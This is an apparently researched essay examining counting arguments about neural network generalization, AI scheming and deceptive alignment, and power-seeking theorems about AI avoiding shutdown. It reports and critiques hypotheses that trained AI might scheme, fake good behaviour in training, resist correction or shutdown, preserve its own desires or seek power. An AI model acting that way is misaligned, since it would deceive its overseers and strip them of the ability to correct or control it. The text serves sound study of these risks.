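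Gradient descent does much better in some of these cases. An earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues shows that, for products of two matrices and suitable measurements, gradient descent from small random weights recovers the table almost perfectly, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues say theirs is the first proof of a case where guess and check does worse than gradient descent.

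Their theorem on depth assumes that the true table has rank one, that the measurements are suitable, and that each random product is rescaled to a standard size. In that case

1 − P(L_gen < cε | L_train < ε) = O(1/d)

where c depends only on the measurements. The left side is the chance that weights which fit the data fail to generalize, and it shrinks at least in proportion to 1/d. Multiplying many random matrices explains this. Each one stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. If one direction gains on the next by a factor of 1.5 each time, it is 58 times as long after ten matrices. The product of many matrices is therefore close to rank one.

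The answer in this theorem also has that form, so depth helps because random deep products tend to have the form that the model has to learn. The theorem does not show that guess and check would recover a table with several independent patterns. The theorem on width is also limited, because it requires each layer's activation function to be antisymmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. This excludes ReLU, a very common choice.

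Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends with five-by-five tables and 15 measurements, but evidence from other networks is mixed. Zhang's spiral networks also got better with depth and worse with width. But in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, random draws from the wider model beat those from the base model in five of six comparisons. Peleg and Hein found that depth made both methods worse, though they suspected other factors had influenced this result.

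### The volume around one network

None of these methods can yet sample a language model. Measuring the space around a single trained network takes less computation. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines a network's *local volume* as the probability that random initial weights fall in the region around it where the network behaves almost the same. The method starts at the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the behaviour has changed by more than a set amount, at some distance r. If every setting of the network's n weights counts equally, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions.

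The power n makes this average hard to estimate. With 31 million weights, a direction that is 0.1% longer counts about 10^13,456 times as much. A sample of directions will almost certainly miss the longest ones, so the estimate is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by choosing more directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, but they do not know how close their estimates are to the true value.

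For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a local volume of about one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), which is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. The region contains networks whose predictions differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats, which means they give a typical next word or word fragment about 1% less probability. In their measurements the volume grows roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters, so allowing a difference of 1 nat would multiply it by about 10^31,000,000.

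This number covers only one network's neighbourhood, so it doesn't measure how strongly training selects for good networks. Many other networks are equally good. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, and 1,000 neurons have about 4 × 10^2,567 orders. Other training runs would also end in regions with different but equally useful behaviour. To calculate the enrichment of good language models, we would need the total volume of all these regions and the probability that training reaches any of them. The probability that training reaches this particular region is also extremely small.

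Comparisons between local volumes are more informative than the individual numbers. Scherlis and Belrose found that a poisoned image classifier had a smaller local volume than an ordinary one at the end of training, which fits the volume hypothesis. But the poisoned classifier had the larger volume for much of training, until it began to overfit. Pythia's local volume shrank as it learned, so a larger volume doesn't indicate a better network when the networks compared fit their data to different degrees.

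Fan and colleagues trained some networks on 60 MNIST images and others on all 60,000, then measured the size of the region around each network in which the loss on the 60 images stayed low. The networks trained on 60 images had much larger regions, but they classified only about 68% of test images correctly, compared with 98% for the networks trained on all 60,000. The better solutions also fit the 60 images, but their regions were too small for training on those images alone to find. With more data, the regions around the worse solutions shrank faster than the regions around the better ones.

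This pattern held for all the image collections Fan and colleagues tried, but not for modular arithmetic or a spiral problem. With enough data, training on these tasks sometimes ended in regions smaller than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that small regions of the same kind may be so numerous that they fill more space in total, but their method cannot check this because it measures one region at a time.

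A large region of low loss can also have a small basin of attraction. Scherlis and Belrose think that training probably does not sample weights exactly in proportion to volume, since gradient descent shrinks a cloud of weights faster in steep directions than in flat ones. They find it more plausible that the share of training runs ending in each whole region is proportional to the region's size. They propose testing this by estimating the volume of initial weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. That volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour.

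## Counting goals: the argument that most AI goals are bad

Some arguments hold that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic because bad goals far outnumber good ones, where a good goal is one that people could safely let a very capable AI pursue. Depending on the argument, the things to count are possible minds, motivations that fit the same training, or models that scheme. Although anyone can test a randomly drawn image classifier on new images, nobody knows how to test a randomly drawn network for its goals, so these arguments rest on counts that nobody has made.

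### Possible minds

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, considers every mind that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A trillion bits have 2^(10^12) possible settings. A claim about all these minds therefore has about that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true. Applied to goals, the argument runs:

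1. The space of possible minds is enormous.
2. So it contains very capable minds with almost any goal.
3. So intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the name *orthogonality thesis* for a similar claim, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

This version is only about what is possible. The size of a space supports claims that something exists in it, but not claims about how common it is. Even if only one mind in a billion billion has some property, a space this large contains a vast number of such minds.

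Later statements, collected by Gyges, make claims about probability. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the AI wants them) would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, and that it would be unlikely to prefer something like a diverse civilization by chance. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it.

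The 2013 statement, unlike the 2025 one, assumes a random draw. To get from the first to the second, we must assume that training has little or no bias towards good goals, or at least far too little to reach such a small target. The argument depends entirely on this assumption, which the size of mind space does not support.

Gyges compares the argument with the creationist count of proteins. Drawing a mind at random would amount to using a large, untrained network with random weights, which produces noise. Real AI systems learn from data that people wrote, and each new one resembles its predecessors. Gyges therefore likens worrying about the size of the whole space to arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Gyges also accuses the argument's defenders of retreating, when challenged, from claiming that disaster is nearly certain to claiming that it is possible.

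The comparison counts against arguments that rely only on the size of mind space, because training doesn't spread over that space, and it moves through it with a bias. But a bias towards human language and useful work doesn't guarantee good goals. Gyges accepts that incautious developers could still end up with a disastrous AI.

The creationist count is also about whether evolution finds anything that works, whereas the worry about AI is about which goals lie behind good performance, and training may not select between them. In this respect, the AI count is more like the count of RNA shapes. But the RNA count succeeds because it counts sequences, which are what mutation changes. Gradient descent changes weights, and nobody knows how many weight settings produce each goal.

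### Motivations that fit the same training

Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument that starts from AI systems that do well in training. Their example, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, is an AI trained to paint a barn red. It need not care about red barns. It might like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely it has a whole mixture of preferences. In outline:

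1. Training rewards an AI for how it behaves in training.
2. Many different mixtures of motivations produce the rewarded behaviour there.
3. They lead to different behaviour once the AI is much smarter or has more control over its surroundings.
4. Few of them lead to behaviour that people would want.
5. So the AI will probably end up pursuing something that people do not want.

The first three premises are plausible and do not depend on counting goals. If even two motivations fit the training equally well, good performance does not show what an AI wants. The conclusion also depends on premise 4 and on an unstated assumption that training does not favour the few good mixtures.

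Yudkowsky and Soares support this with the example of evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce. People enjoy video games and concerts, but few queue to donate to sperm and egg banks. In an informal online poll of more than 1,500 people, about 49% said they would not pay a dollar to have a million of next year's children each carry one of their chromosomes. If Anyone Builds It equates this with having 21,739 children, but a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the right figure is about 43,000. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously.

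Evolution shows that selection for one result can produce minds that want something else. This is evidence about an optimizing process, not a count of possible goals. How far it applies to AI depends on how closely training resembles evolution, which we can't determine by counting possible motivations. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evidence about training matters. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they call one sign that good behaviours may occur together a positive but minor update.

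### From random models to trained ones

The argument about scheming is more specific. A schemer performs well in training because this helps it to gain power later, so almost any long-term goal could lie behind its good behaviour. Mark Xu gives an early version in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* ("SGD" is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, and "deceptive alignment" is roughly scheming):

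1. A powerful model pursues many things, most of them as means to something else.
2. So, for any given objective, most models that pursue it do so as a means.
3. So a random model that pursues the training objective is probably a schemer.
4. So gradient descent will probably produce a schemer, unless it systematically favours other models.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1. Suppose 100 models all have the same final goal, and each also pursues nine other things as means to it. Then 90% of what each model pursues is a means, but every model pursues the shared goal for its own sake. Xu has a more direct reason for step 3, however, which is that only a few final goals match the training objective or point reliably to it, whereas many others give a model a reason to pursue that objective for a while.

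Step 4 puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts the count, but Xu also argues that gradient descent favours schemers. Suppose that a model's goal already agrees with the training objective in 99% of cases. Correcting the goal further improves performance very little, so progress on it slows down. Learning about the world, including the training process, keeps improving performance. Once the model knows enough, it can start to scheme, and there is then no pressure from training to correct its goal. In a made-up numerical example, this happens at step 125, long before the model would have acquired the right goal.

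This argument is about training dynamics. If it is right, schemers could be likely even if good goals were common, and if it is wrong, the number of possible schemers may not matter. Xu suggests several ways it could be wrong. For instance, trainers could look for cases where the model's goal and the training objective conflict, so that training would keep shaping the goal. A model might also care only about the current round of training, and so have no reason to sacrifice anything for later.

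Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, starts from the difficulty of telling models apart by their behaviour:

1. In demanding enough training, a model has to understand fully what its trainers want.
2. Schemers and well-meaning models then behave alike in training.
3. So the biases of the training process decide which kind it produces.
4. If training finds the simplest model that fits, then, as a first approximation, the more numerous kind is simpler to specify and so more likely.
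5. Schemers are the most numerous kind.

To support the last premise, Hubinger borrows an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he hopes to go to heaven. There is only one Jesus and a few Luthers, but anyone who shares Pascal's beliefs about heaven can be a Pascal, whatever else they want.

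Premises 1 to 3 are careful and do not depend on a count. But the analogy counts kinds of people, whereas gradient descent works on weights. In the three-weight network described earlier, one function took up 12 of the 27 settings and eleven others had one each. If the one Jesus corresponded to more weight settings than all the Pascals together, a random draw of weights would usually produce a Jesus. The analogy gives no reason to expect this, but it doesn't rule it out.

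Hubinger says that researchers do not understand the biases of training well, and treats premise 4 as only one of two scenarios. In the other, which he analyses separately with an argument like Xu's, the result depends on the path training takes. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a short summary of his case, adds that schemers are simpler than well-meaning models but slower, because they need more computation. Counting goals does not account for that disadvantage.

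### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two ways of arguing from the number of schemers. The *strict counting argument* is:

1. Models that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Schemers can get high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So there are more possible schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
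4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith does not rely on this version, because gradient descent may be biased toward one class of models over another. Similarly, if there are ten Chinese restaurants near Bob for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well choose a Mexican restaurant.

Selection can also overcome a very lopsided count. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of possible goals, training can reach a non-schemer goal as long as doing so is worth 100 extra steps. A very large training run may have more than a million steps.

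This helps only if the cuts mainly remove schemers. Suppose each step multiplies the odds of getting a non-schemer by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2, the odds are even after 100 steps, and with a factor of 1.1, after about 730. If both kinds get the same reward and gradient descent doesn't otherwise favor either, the factor is 1 and the odds never improve. The argument therefore depends on the premise "other things being equal" in step 4, which counting goals cannot support.

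The version that persuades Carlsmith is the *hazy counting argument*:

1. There are lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, assuming that scheming is a good way to pursue long-term goals.
2. So, without some further account of why training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal. He estimates a 25% chance that a model will scheme if it is goal-directed, somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its situation and produced by standard training on varied, long tasks. A substantial part of this estimate comes from something like the counting argument, but he does not put a number on that part.

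The word "substantial" is hard to define precisely. In a later discussion, Carlsmith imagines a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate out on Saturday, it seems reasonable to put a high probability on Chinese food. That probability is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is.

The probability of a schemer also depends on how the possible models are grouped. Besides schemers, Carlsmith's report describes models that want reward itself, models that want what their trainers specified, and models that want something correlated with the specified goal during training. Giving the four kinds equal weight makes the probability of a schemer 25%, which matches Carlsmith's overall estimate, though he does not derive it this way. Grouping all the non-schemers together makes it 50%, and counting individual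 goals makes it nearly 100%. The hazy argument therefore cannot establish a particular probability, but it does give a reason not to ignore scheming as long as nobody knows what training favours.

The argument also depends on premise 1's assumption that scheming protects a model's goal. It may not, because training could keep changing the goal while the model plays along. If so, far fewer goals would give a model a reason to scheme.

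Carlsmith also thinks that training may work against schemers. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goal, and then keep checking whether it is time to act. In a rough calculation, ten steps of such reasoning use about 0.1% of the 10,000 sequential steps a network might be able to perform. A schemer may have a simpler goal, but the saving is probably small, because a concept such as honesty probably uses at most a millionth of a very large model's capacity, and a schemer needs to understand such concepts anyway. These figures are guesses about two different resources, but they are relevant to what training favours, which counting goals leaves out.

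### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses the parody about memorization described earlier against the strict argument. It also parodies the hazy argument. A network could overfit, or memorize without generalizing, in many ways, so by the same reasoning the possibility that it will do so deserves substantial weight, yet networks mostly generalize.

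Belrose and Pope say the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which they reject altogether. They say that the principle works for coins and dice only because people design them that way, and that it fails even for dice if we list the outcomes differently. If we gave equal probability to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would predict that dice often stop on a corner.

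Some lists of outcomes are bad. A list of end states for a die, for example, should not include corners, because a die cannot rest stably on one. But the method of arbitrary functions shows that the dynamics of a roll or a spin can justify a uniform measure on the right list. So although the count over functions fails, some other count might still work.

Hubinger replied that people should count algorithms or weight settings rather than functions. In his example, a learner sees points on a line and can either learn the line or memorize the points. Many programs compute the same line, because one can add irrelevant text to a short program, so the line can have more programs than memorization does even though it seems to be only one of many solutions. Suppose that programs are strings of 2,000 bits, that describing the line takes 100 of them, and that storing the points takes 1,000. The line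 then has 2^1900 programs, and all the ways of memorizing together have 2^1000. Counting programs therefore predicts that the learner will find the line.

Belrose objected that this measure is not indifferent, since it gives much more weight to short programs. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from treating every bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both are right about the mathematics, because a measure that is uniform over strings is very uneven over functions. But this doesn't show that gradient descent uses the measure. Hubinger said he would be happy to count weight settings, but that nobody understands them well enough to do so effectively.

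Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, made this point in a memo published in March 2024. He argued that the prominent counting arguments provide about zero evidence for scheming because they count the wrong things. A repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, including all the different ways a network can implement the same behaviour. That is much harder than counting functions, and Turner knew of nobody who had done it. He was disputing the claim that a model would become a schemer after ordinary training on text and some light training on human feedback. He still worried about people deliberately building autonomous agents and about states misusing AI.

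Counting weights therefore protects the argument from the parody, but doesn't provide an estimate of how many weight settings produce scheming. When researchers randomly sampled digit classifiers, they could measure how many of the networks classified new images correctly. A similar estimate for scheming would require sampled models capable enough to scheme and a way to recognize the ones that do.

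Carlsmith defended the hazy argument differently. Suppose that Bob's town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he went golfing. We would have wrongly guessed a cinema, but that gives us little reason to change our minds about the restaurant. Likewise, it may have been reasonable to give substantial weight to overfitting before anyone had trained large networks. To use the overfitting case against the argument for scheming, a critic has to name a property that gradient descent selects for, show that it explains why networks generalize, and show that schemers lack it.

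This reply seems right. A schemer is not overfitting in the usual sense, because it also does well on new test questions, and for the same reason as in training. Its behaviour differs when it has a real opportunity to gain power, which ordinary tests do not provide. But the reply only shows that successful generalization leaves much of the question open, and gives no reason to think scheming is more likely.

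Another critic disputed Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize "the way humans want". Gradient descent has no access to what people want. According to this critic, engineers have learned to guess how a network will generalize, and when it generalizes badly, they collect more varied data and try again. This works for failures that show up in tests, but a successful schemer would hide the failure, so the engineers would not know what to fix.

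### A slot for goals

Belrose and Pope have a second argument for readers who still accept some form of indifference. Under Huemer's rule, indifference applies only to the variable that explains the others. Goals would qualify if an AI had a general-purpose engine for achieving things and a separate slot that held its goal. They call this picture *goal realism*. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many context-dependent habits and that talk of its goals is a way of summarizing them.

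They argue that keeping goals separate is inefficient, since a network that specializes in one task can leave out information useful only for other goals. They also argue that even an explicit goal inside a system may not describe what the whole system does. For example, a hospital planner might use a language model to propose operation plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. A harder search would find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than make the planner blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

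Belrose and Pope also compare goal realism with a puzzle raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and natural selection cannot settle which of the two the frog is "really" after. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. They think the question has no precise answer, and that evolution and training need only produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to encounter.

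If they are right, a list of possible goals is a poor state space, because counting goals would be like counting names for behaviours without asking which behaviours the training data produce. But the danger remains, because in a new environment a black dot may not be a fly. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which of an AI's habits will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith also points out that people do have explicit goals. Someone who books a flight because they want to go to New York represents that goal, and a capable AI could do the same. In reply to someone else, one of the essay's authors said that they had not meant to rule out AIs that are "well-described as having goals". Saying that an AI fits that description is a weaker claim than saying it represents its goals, and a goal reductionist can accept it.

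Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, thinks the parody fails for a different reason. In a comment on the essay, he argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. A specification that sets the goal to whatever random bits are in memory is shorter than one that sets it to helpfulness. Suppose the goal slot has 20 bits and only one setting means helpfulness. Counting settings gives helpfulness a chance of about one in a million. Measuring simplicity gives the same answer, because fixing the slot takes 20 more bits.

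Byrnes then makes the case in three steps:

1. The argument is about powerful AI, so it takes for granted a model that can plan far ahead and deceive people.
2. For such a model, good performance in training is the best way to achieve almost any goal.
3. So training performance rules out almost no goals, and nearly all of them are bad.

This explains why networks can generalize well on ordinary tasks even if the counting argument about powerful AI is sound. Most functions that get some sums right get others wrong, but a capable planner with almost any goal would have a reason to get them all right. Zack Davis, a writer on AI who had praised the essay's main point in a review, lowered his rating of it after reading Byrnes's comment. He said he had been assuming networks favour fast computations, and that he needed to think more about models that can already deceive.

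The second step matters most, and it depends on whether the model can scheme before training has shaped its goal. If it can, its good performance reveals almost nothing about the goal. But a model learns to plan gradually. As Carlsmith notes, before a model understands that it is in training, training penalizes any goal that makes it sacrifice reward. The slot would then no longer contain random bits by the time the model could protect them. The argument also needs a slot that the rest of training doesn't change, and Belrose and Pope deny that such a slot exists.

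Byrnes accepts much of this for weaker systems. He agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom if informed scheming is unrealistic for other reasons. He also doubts that scheming is a good way to think about even the best current language models. His argument therefore applies only where informed scheming is a realistic possibility, and counting goals cannot show where that is.

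Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less, at least 250 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate. Refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it, so justifying such a low estimate also requires evidence that training discourages scheming.

Belrose and Pope briefly give some reasons to doubt that training would produce a schemer. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning. Networks also prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. And parts of the brain that learn in similar ways, such as the language cortex, do not scheme. These points are relevant, but they seem too weak to justify odds of a thousand to one against scheming. A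 model that writes out its reasoning can follow long chains of thought even if each pass through the network is shallow, and whole people sometimes scheme even though their language cortex does not.

### Are good goals rare on every reasonable measure?

Some defenders accept that no single measure is correct but argue that this doesn't matter. One commenter told Davis that on every measure that seems reasonable, an AI would care about things other than human values. The same strategy made Bernoulli's argument about the planets convincing.

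Davis asked what counting contributes once some possibilities get more weight than others. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every exact guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. The commenter answered that one multiplies each possibility by its probability. That is correct, but the result then depends on the probabilities, which need their own justification.

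The coin example also shows that a lot depends on how accurate the answer has to be. After 1,000 tosses, the estimate is usually within 0.03 of the true value, which is good enough for most purposes. If a nearly right goal were good enough too, the set of good goals would include much more than the single best one. Someone who says good goals are rare on every measure has to argue that near misses are disastrous, and the number of possible goals doesn't show that.

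Davis's main objection is that the argument must not rule out what deep learning already does well. The commenter had said that, weighted by any reasonable guess about how networks learn, the generalizations people do not want vastly outnumber the ones they do. Davis asked why this would not also apply to image classifiers, speech synthesis and chatbots. Language models, for example, follow instructions in other languages even though they learned to follow instructions from English examples. Davis argues that "you don't get what you want out of training" is a poor argument if it also implies that today's systems do not work, but he does not conclude that advanced AI will be safe.

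This objection is decisive against the general claim that training produces unwanted behaviour because so many behaviours fit the data. It has less force against Byrnes's version, which predicts good behaviour in today's systems and trouble only in models that can scheme. A defender can therefore avoid the objection by making the argument more specific, but must then show that models capable of scheming will arise and that their goals will still be nearly arbitrary when they do.

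In May 2026, users of the online forum LessWrong returned to the choice of measure through Bertrand's problem about random chords. The original poster argued that describing a complicated mind by its goal is like drawing the globe on a flat map. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and the share of goals that are good may depend just as much on how minds are mapped to goals. The poster also argued that disagreements about AI risk often come from using different mappings.

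One commenter objected that this only moves the problem up a level. There are many possible measures, and almost none of them give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", open to the same objection. It would need a measure over measures, and no one in the exchange supplied one.

The commenter then gave the example of a network with a quadrillion layers. Some of the possible settings of its weights would presumably produce a superintelligence, but the commenter argued that only an extremely small fraction of those would produce a friendly one. To make friendly ones likely, someone would have to add a lot of very specific information to the distribution over settings.

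This may well be true of random weights, but training adds a lot of specific information, because the data record in detail what people say and value. Whether gradient descent uses that information to shape an AI's goals, or only to make it better at predicting people, depends on how training works. The author replied with an example from biology. Of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction produce legs, yet it is not hard to find a selection process that reliably produces them. Nobody knows how hard it is to find a process that reliably produces AI that doesn't kill people.

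By the end, the two disagreed less than it had seemed. The author agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how people train real systems. The commenter offered illustrative numbers, warning that they were the first to come to mind. A random superintelligent network might have a 1 in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly. Training on text might raise this to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. On those numbers, training makes friendly AI about 5 × 10^9,998 times as likely, and the commenter agreed that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the odds.

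## Counting reward functions: the power-seeking theorems

Goals can be counted exactly in a small model where each goal is a list of numbers. The best-known results of this kind come partly from Alex Turner, who later rejected the counting arguments for scheming. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments, most such goals make it best for an AI to avoid shutdown.

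### One choice and four endings

Suppose an AI can either shut down permanently or walk into a corridor. From the corridor it can enter room A, B or C, where it stays forever. A *reward function* gives each state a number, which the AI collects at every step it spends there. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the *discount rate* γ is between 0 and 1. Rewards in the distant future therefore count for more when γ is near 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an *optimal policy* collects the highest possible discounted total.

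Adding up the discounted rewards shows that shutting down is optimal if

R(off) > (1 − γ)R(corridor) + γ max[R(A), R(B), R(C)]

If every reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, the corridor's reward averages 1/2 and the highest of the three rooms' rewards averages 3/4. The chance that R(off) exceeds the right-hand side is one minus the average of that side, or 1/2 − γ/4.

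When γ is 0, only the next step's reward counts, and shutdown is optimal for half of all reward functions. At γ = 0.9 the share is 27.5%. As γ approaches 1 it falls to a quarter, because only the four end states (shutdown and the three rooms) matter and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. With 999 rooms instead of three, the limit would be one in a thousand.

Turner's informal explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, applies the same reasoning to tic-tac-toe. (MDPs are Markov decision processes, models like this one in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.) In one position, a move that continues the game leaves five possible final boards and is optimal for 50% of reward functions if the AI gives enough weight to future reward. Each move that ends the game immediately is optimal for only 10%.

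We can get a similar result without drawing rewards at random. If the AI is rewarded only for where it ends up, with 10 for shutdown and 5, 2 and 0 for the three rooms, it will shut down. But there are 24 ways to assign the same four numbers to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same split. The 24 reward functions form the *orbit* of the original one.

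### What the theorems count

Turner and colleagues extend this count to much larger environments. Suppose some relabeling of the states matches everything the AI could do after action Y to something it could do after action X. If the AI has no other way to reach the states that X and Y lead to, then X is optimal for at least as many permutations of any reward function as Y is. They also show that if an AI maximizes its long-run average reward, then for any state, at least as many permutations make it optimal to end up somewhere else as to stay there forever. Models usually represent shutdown as a state the AI never leaves.

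The paper defines a state's *power* as the average reward, over many reward functions, that an AI could get from there by acting optimally. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the corridor has a power of 3/4 and shutdown has a power of 1/2. But a less powerful option can be optimal for most reward functions. In one of the explainer's examples, moving into a dead end is optimal for about 91% of reward functions drawn from a particular distribution.

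These results count permutations of a reward function and give each one equal weight. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the AI can see which one it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. The model doesn't describe how an AI learns or where its reward function comes from.

### Changing the target

An AI does not have to act optimally for the count to work. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, describe an AI by a function that takes a parameter θ and gives the probability of each outcome. The parameter could be a utility function or the reward that developers use in training. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as shutdown and the three rooms. The function is *retargetable* from A to B if rearranging θ can turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n ways to do this, the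 proof goes as follows:

1. Take every setting in an orbit that makes A more likely than B.
2. Rearrange each of them in all n ways. By assumption, the results are all different, and they all make B more likely than A.
3. So the orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

In the example with three rooms, n is 3. The result does not require the AI to choose well. An AI that always went to the end state with the lowest reward would still shut down in only six of the 24 permutations. The result comes from the number of rooms, not from anything like a drive to survive. The theorem does not apply to an AI that shuts down whatever θ is, because no permutation changes what it does.

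Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training, using the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the value of the items cannot make it leave. A better algorithm might find a sword a few rooms away. If it still chooses to stay in the first room and hold a key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would make it leave to get the sword. They therefore expect better training algorithms to be more retargetable. They speculate that advanced training will, for most settings of the reward function, produce AIs that tend to seek power.

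### From most reward functions to a trained AI

In a thesis, Turner (2022) used the theorems to make a forecast, writing that because most agent goals conflict with ours, the agent "would very probably resist correction". This forecast treats the AI's goal as a random pick from an orbit. The theorems limit u, the share of permutations for which shutdown is optimal, but the forecast depends on P, the probability that training produces an AI that accepts shutdown. Developers who want such an AI will not choose among the 24 permutations at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although this may be hard.

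The philosopher David Thorstad illustrates the problem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) with someone who could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 permutations of these values, the person would most want to commit a crime. We can't infer from this count how likely the person was to grow up with such values. Listing more crimes would increase the number of criminal permutations without putting the old lady in more danger.

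Thorstad also expects a superintelligent AI to learn enough about morality to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity. The evidence for this is thin. It includes a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. An AI can know the right answer without acting on it, and a scheming AI would give the same reply. But the objection to the count does not depend on this expectation.

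The count is easy to reverse. Another of Thorstad's examples replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless internal states. In Dreamland the AI can do things like count sheep, but it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still three rooms, a far-sighted AI with independent random rewards will enter Dreamland 10 times in 13, or 77% of the time. The danger would be easy to fix if this worked on real AIs. If it would not, presumably because an AI would value all the dream states about equally, then the number of states does not determine what the AI does.

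The count was supposed to work without assumptions about what the AI cares about. A defender can answer that the futures open to a running AI differ from one another much more than dreams about sheep do, which is plausible but is itself such an assumption.

Avoiding shutdown is also far from taking over the world. An AI that wants to save the whales needs power in the theorems' sense, because it needs to be able to achieve its goals. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires a much stronger claim, that many AIs would pursue power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity. By analogy, Thorstad would not rob a bank, even though money would help with many of Thorstad's goals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone.

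### Randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow works out what a perfectly rational AI called Sia would do if its desires were drawn at random. The desirability of each way the world could turn out is drawn independently, from symmetric distributions with the same average. The description of a world includes what Sia chose, so Sia can care about an act itself as well as its results.

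In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With n acts, each has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being the best, which is 25% for three acts. If desirabilities follow a bell curve, Sia's preferences are biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with many possible results is an average over their desirabilities, so it is usually close to the middle and less often the highest. The bias can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, their chances of being the best are 38%, 33% and 29%.

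Single decisions leave out the main reason to seek power, which is to be in a better position later. Gallow finds two more biases in sequences of decisions, one of which favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and later choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can choose the better of two worlds, whereas adopting new ones leads to only one. Sia therefore keeps its desires more than half of the time, and two-thirds of the time if all desirabilities have the same distribution.

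The other bias favours choices that allow more choices later. In one game, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and taking a prize ends the game. With four prizes and the same assumptions, Sia waits on the first day 75% of the time. The same share of permutations favours the corridor over shutdown, so Gallow and Turner agree about cases this simple.

They differ about what follows for real AIs. Gallow argues that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival. If Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again each time it survives, it will tend to play. Killing everyone might even leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents force it to make more decisions.

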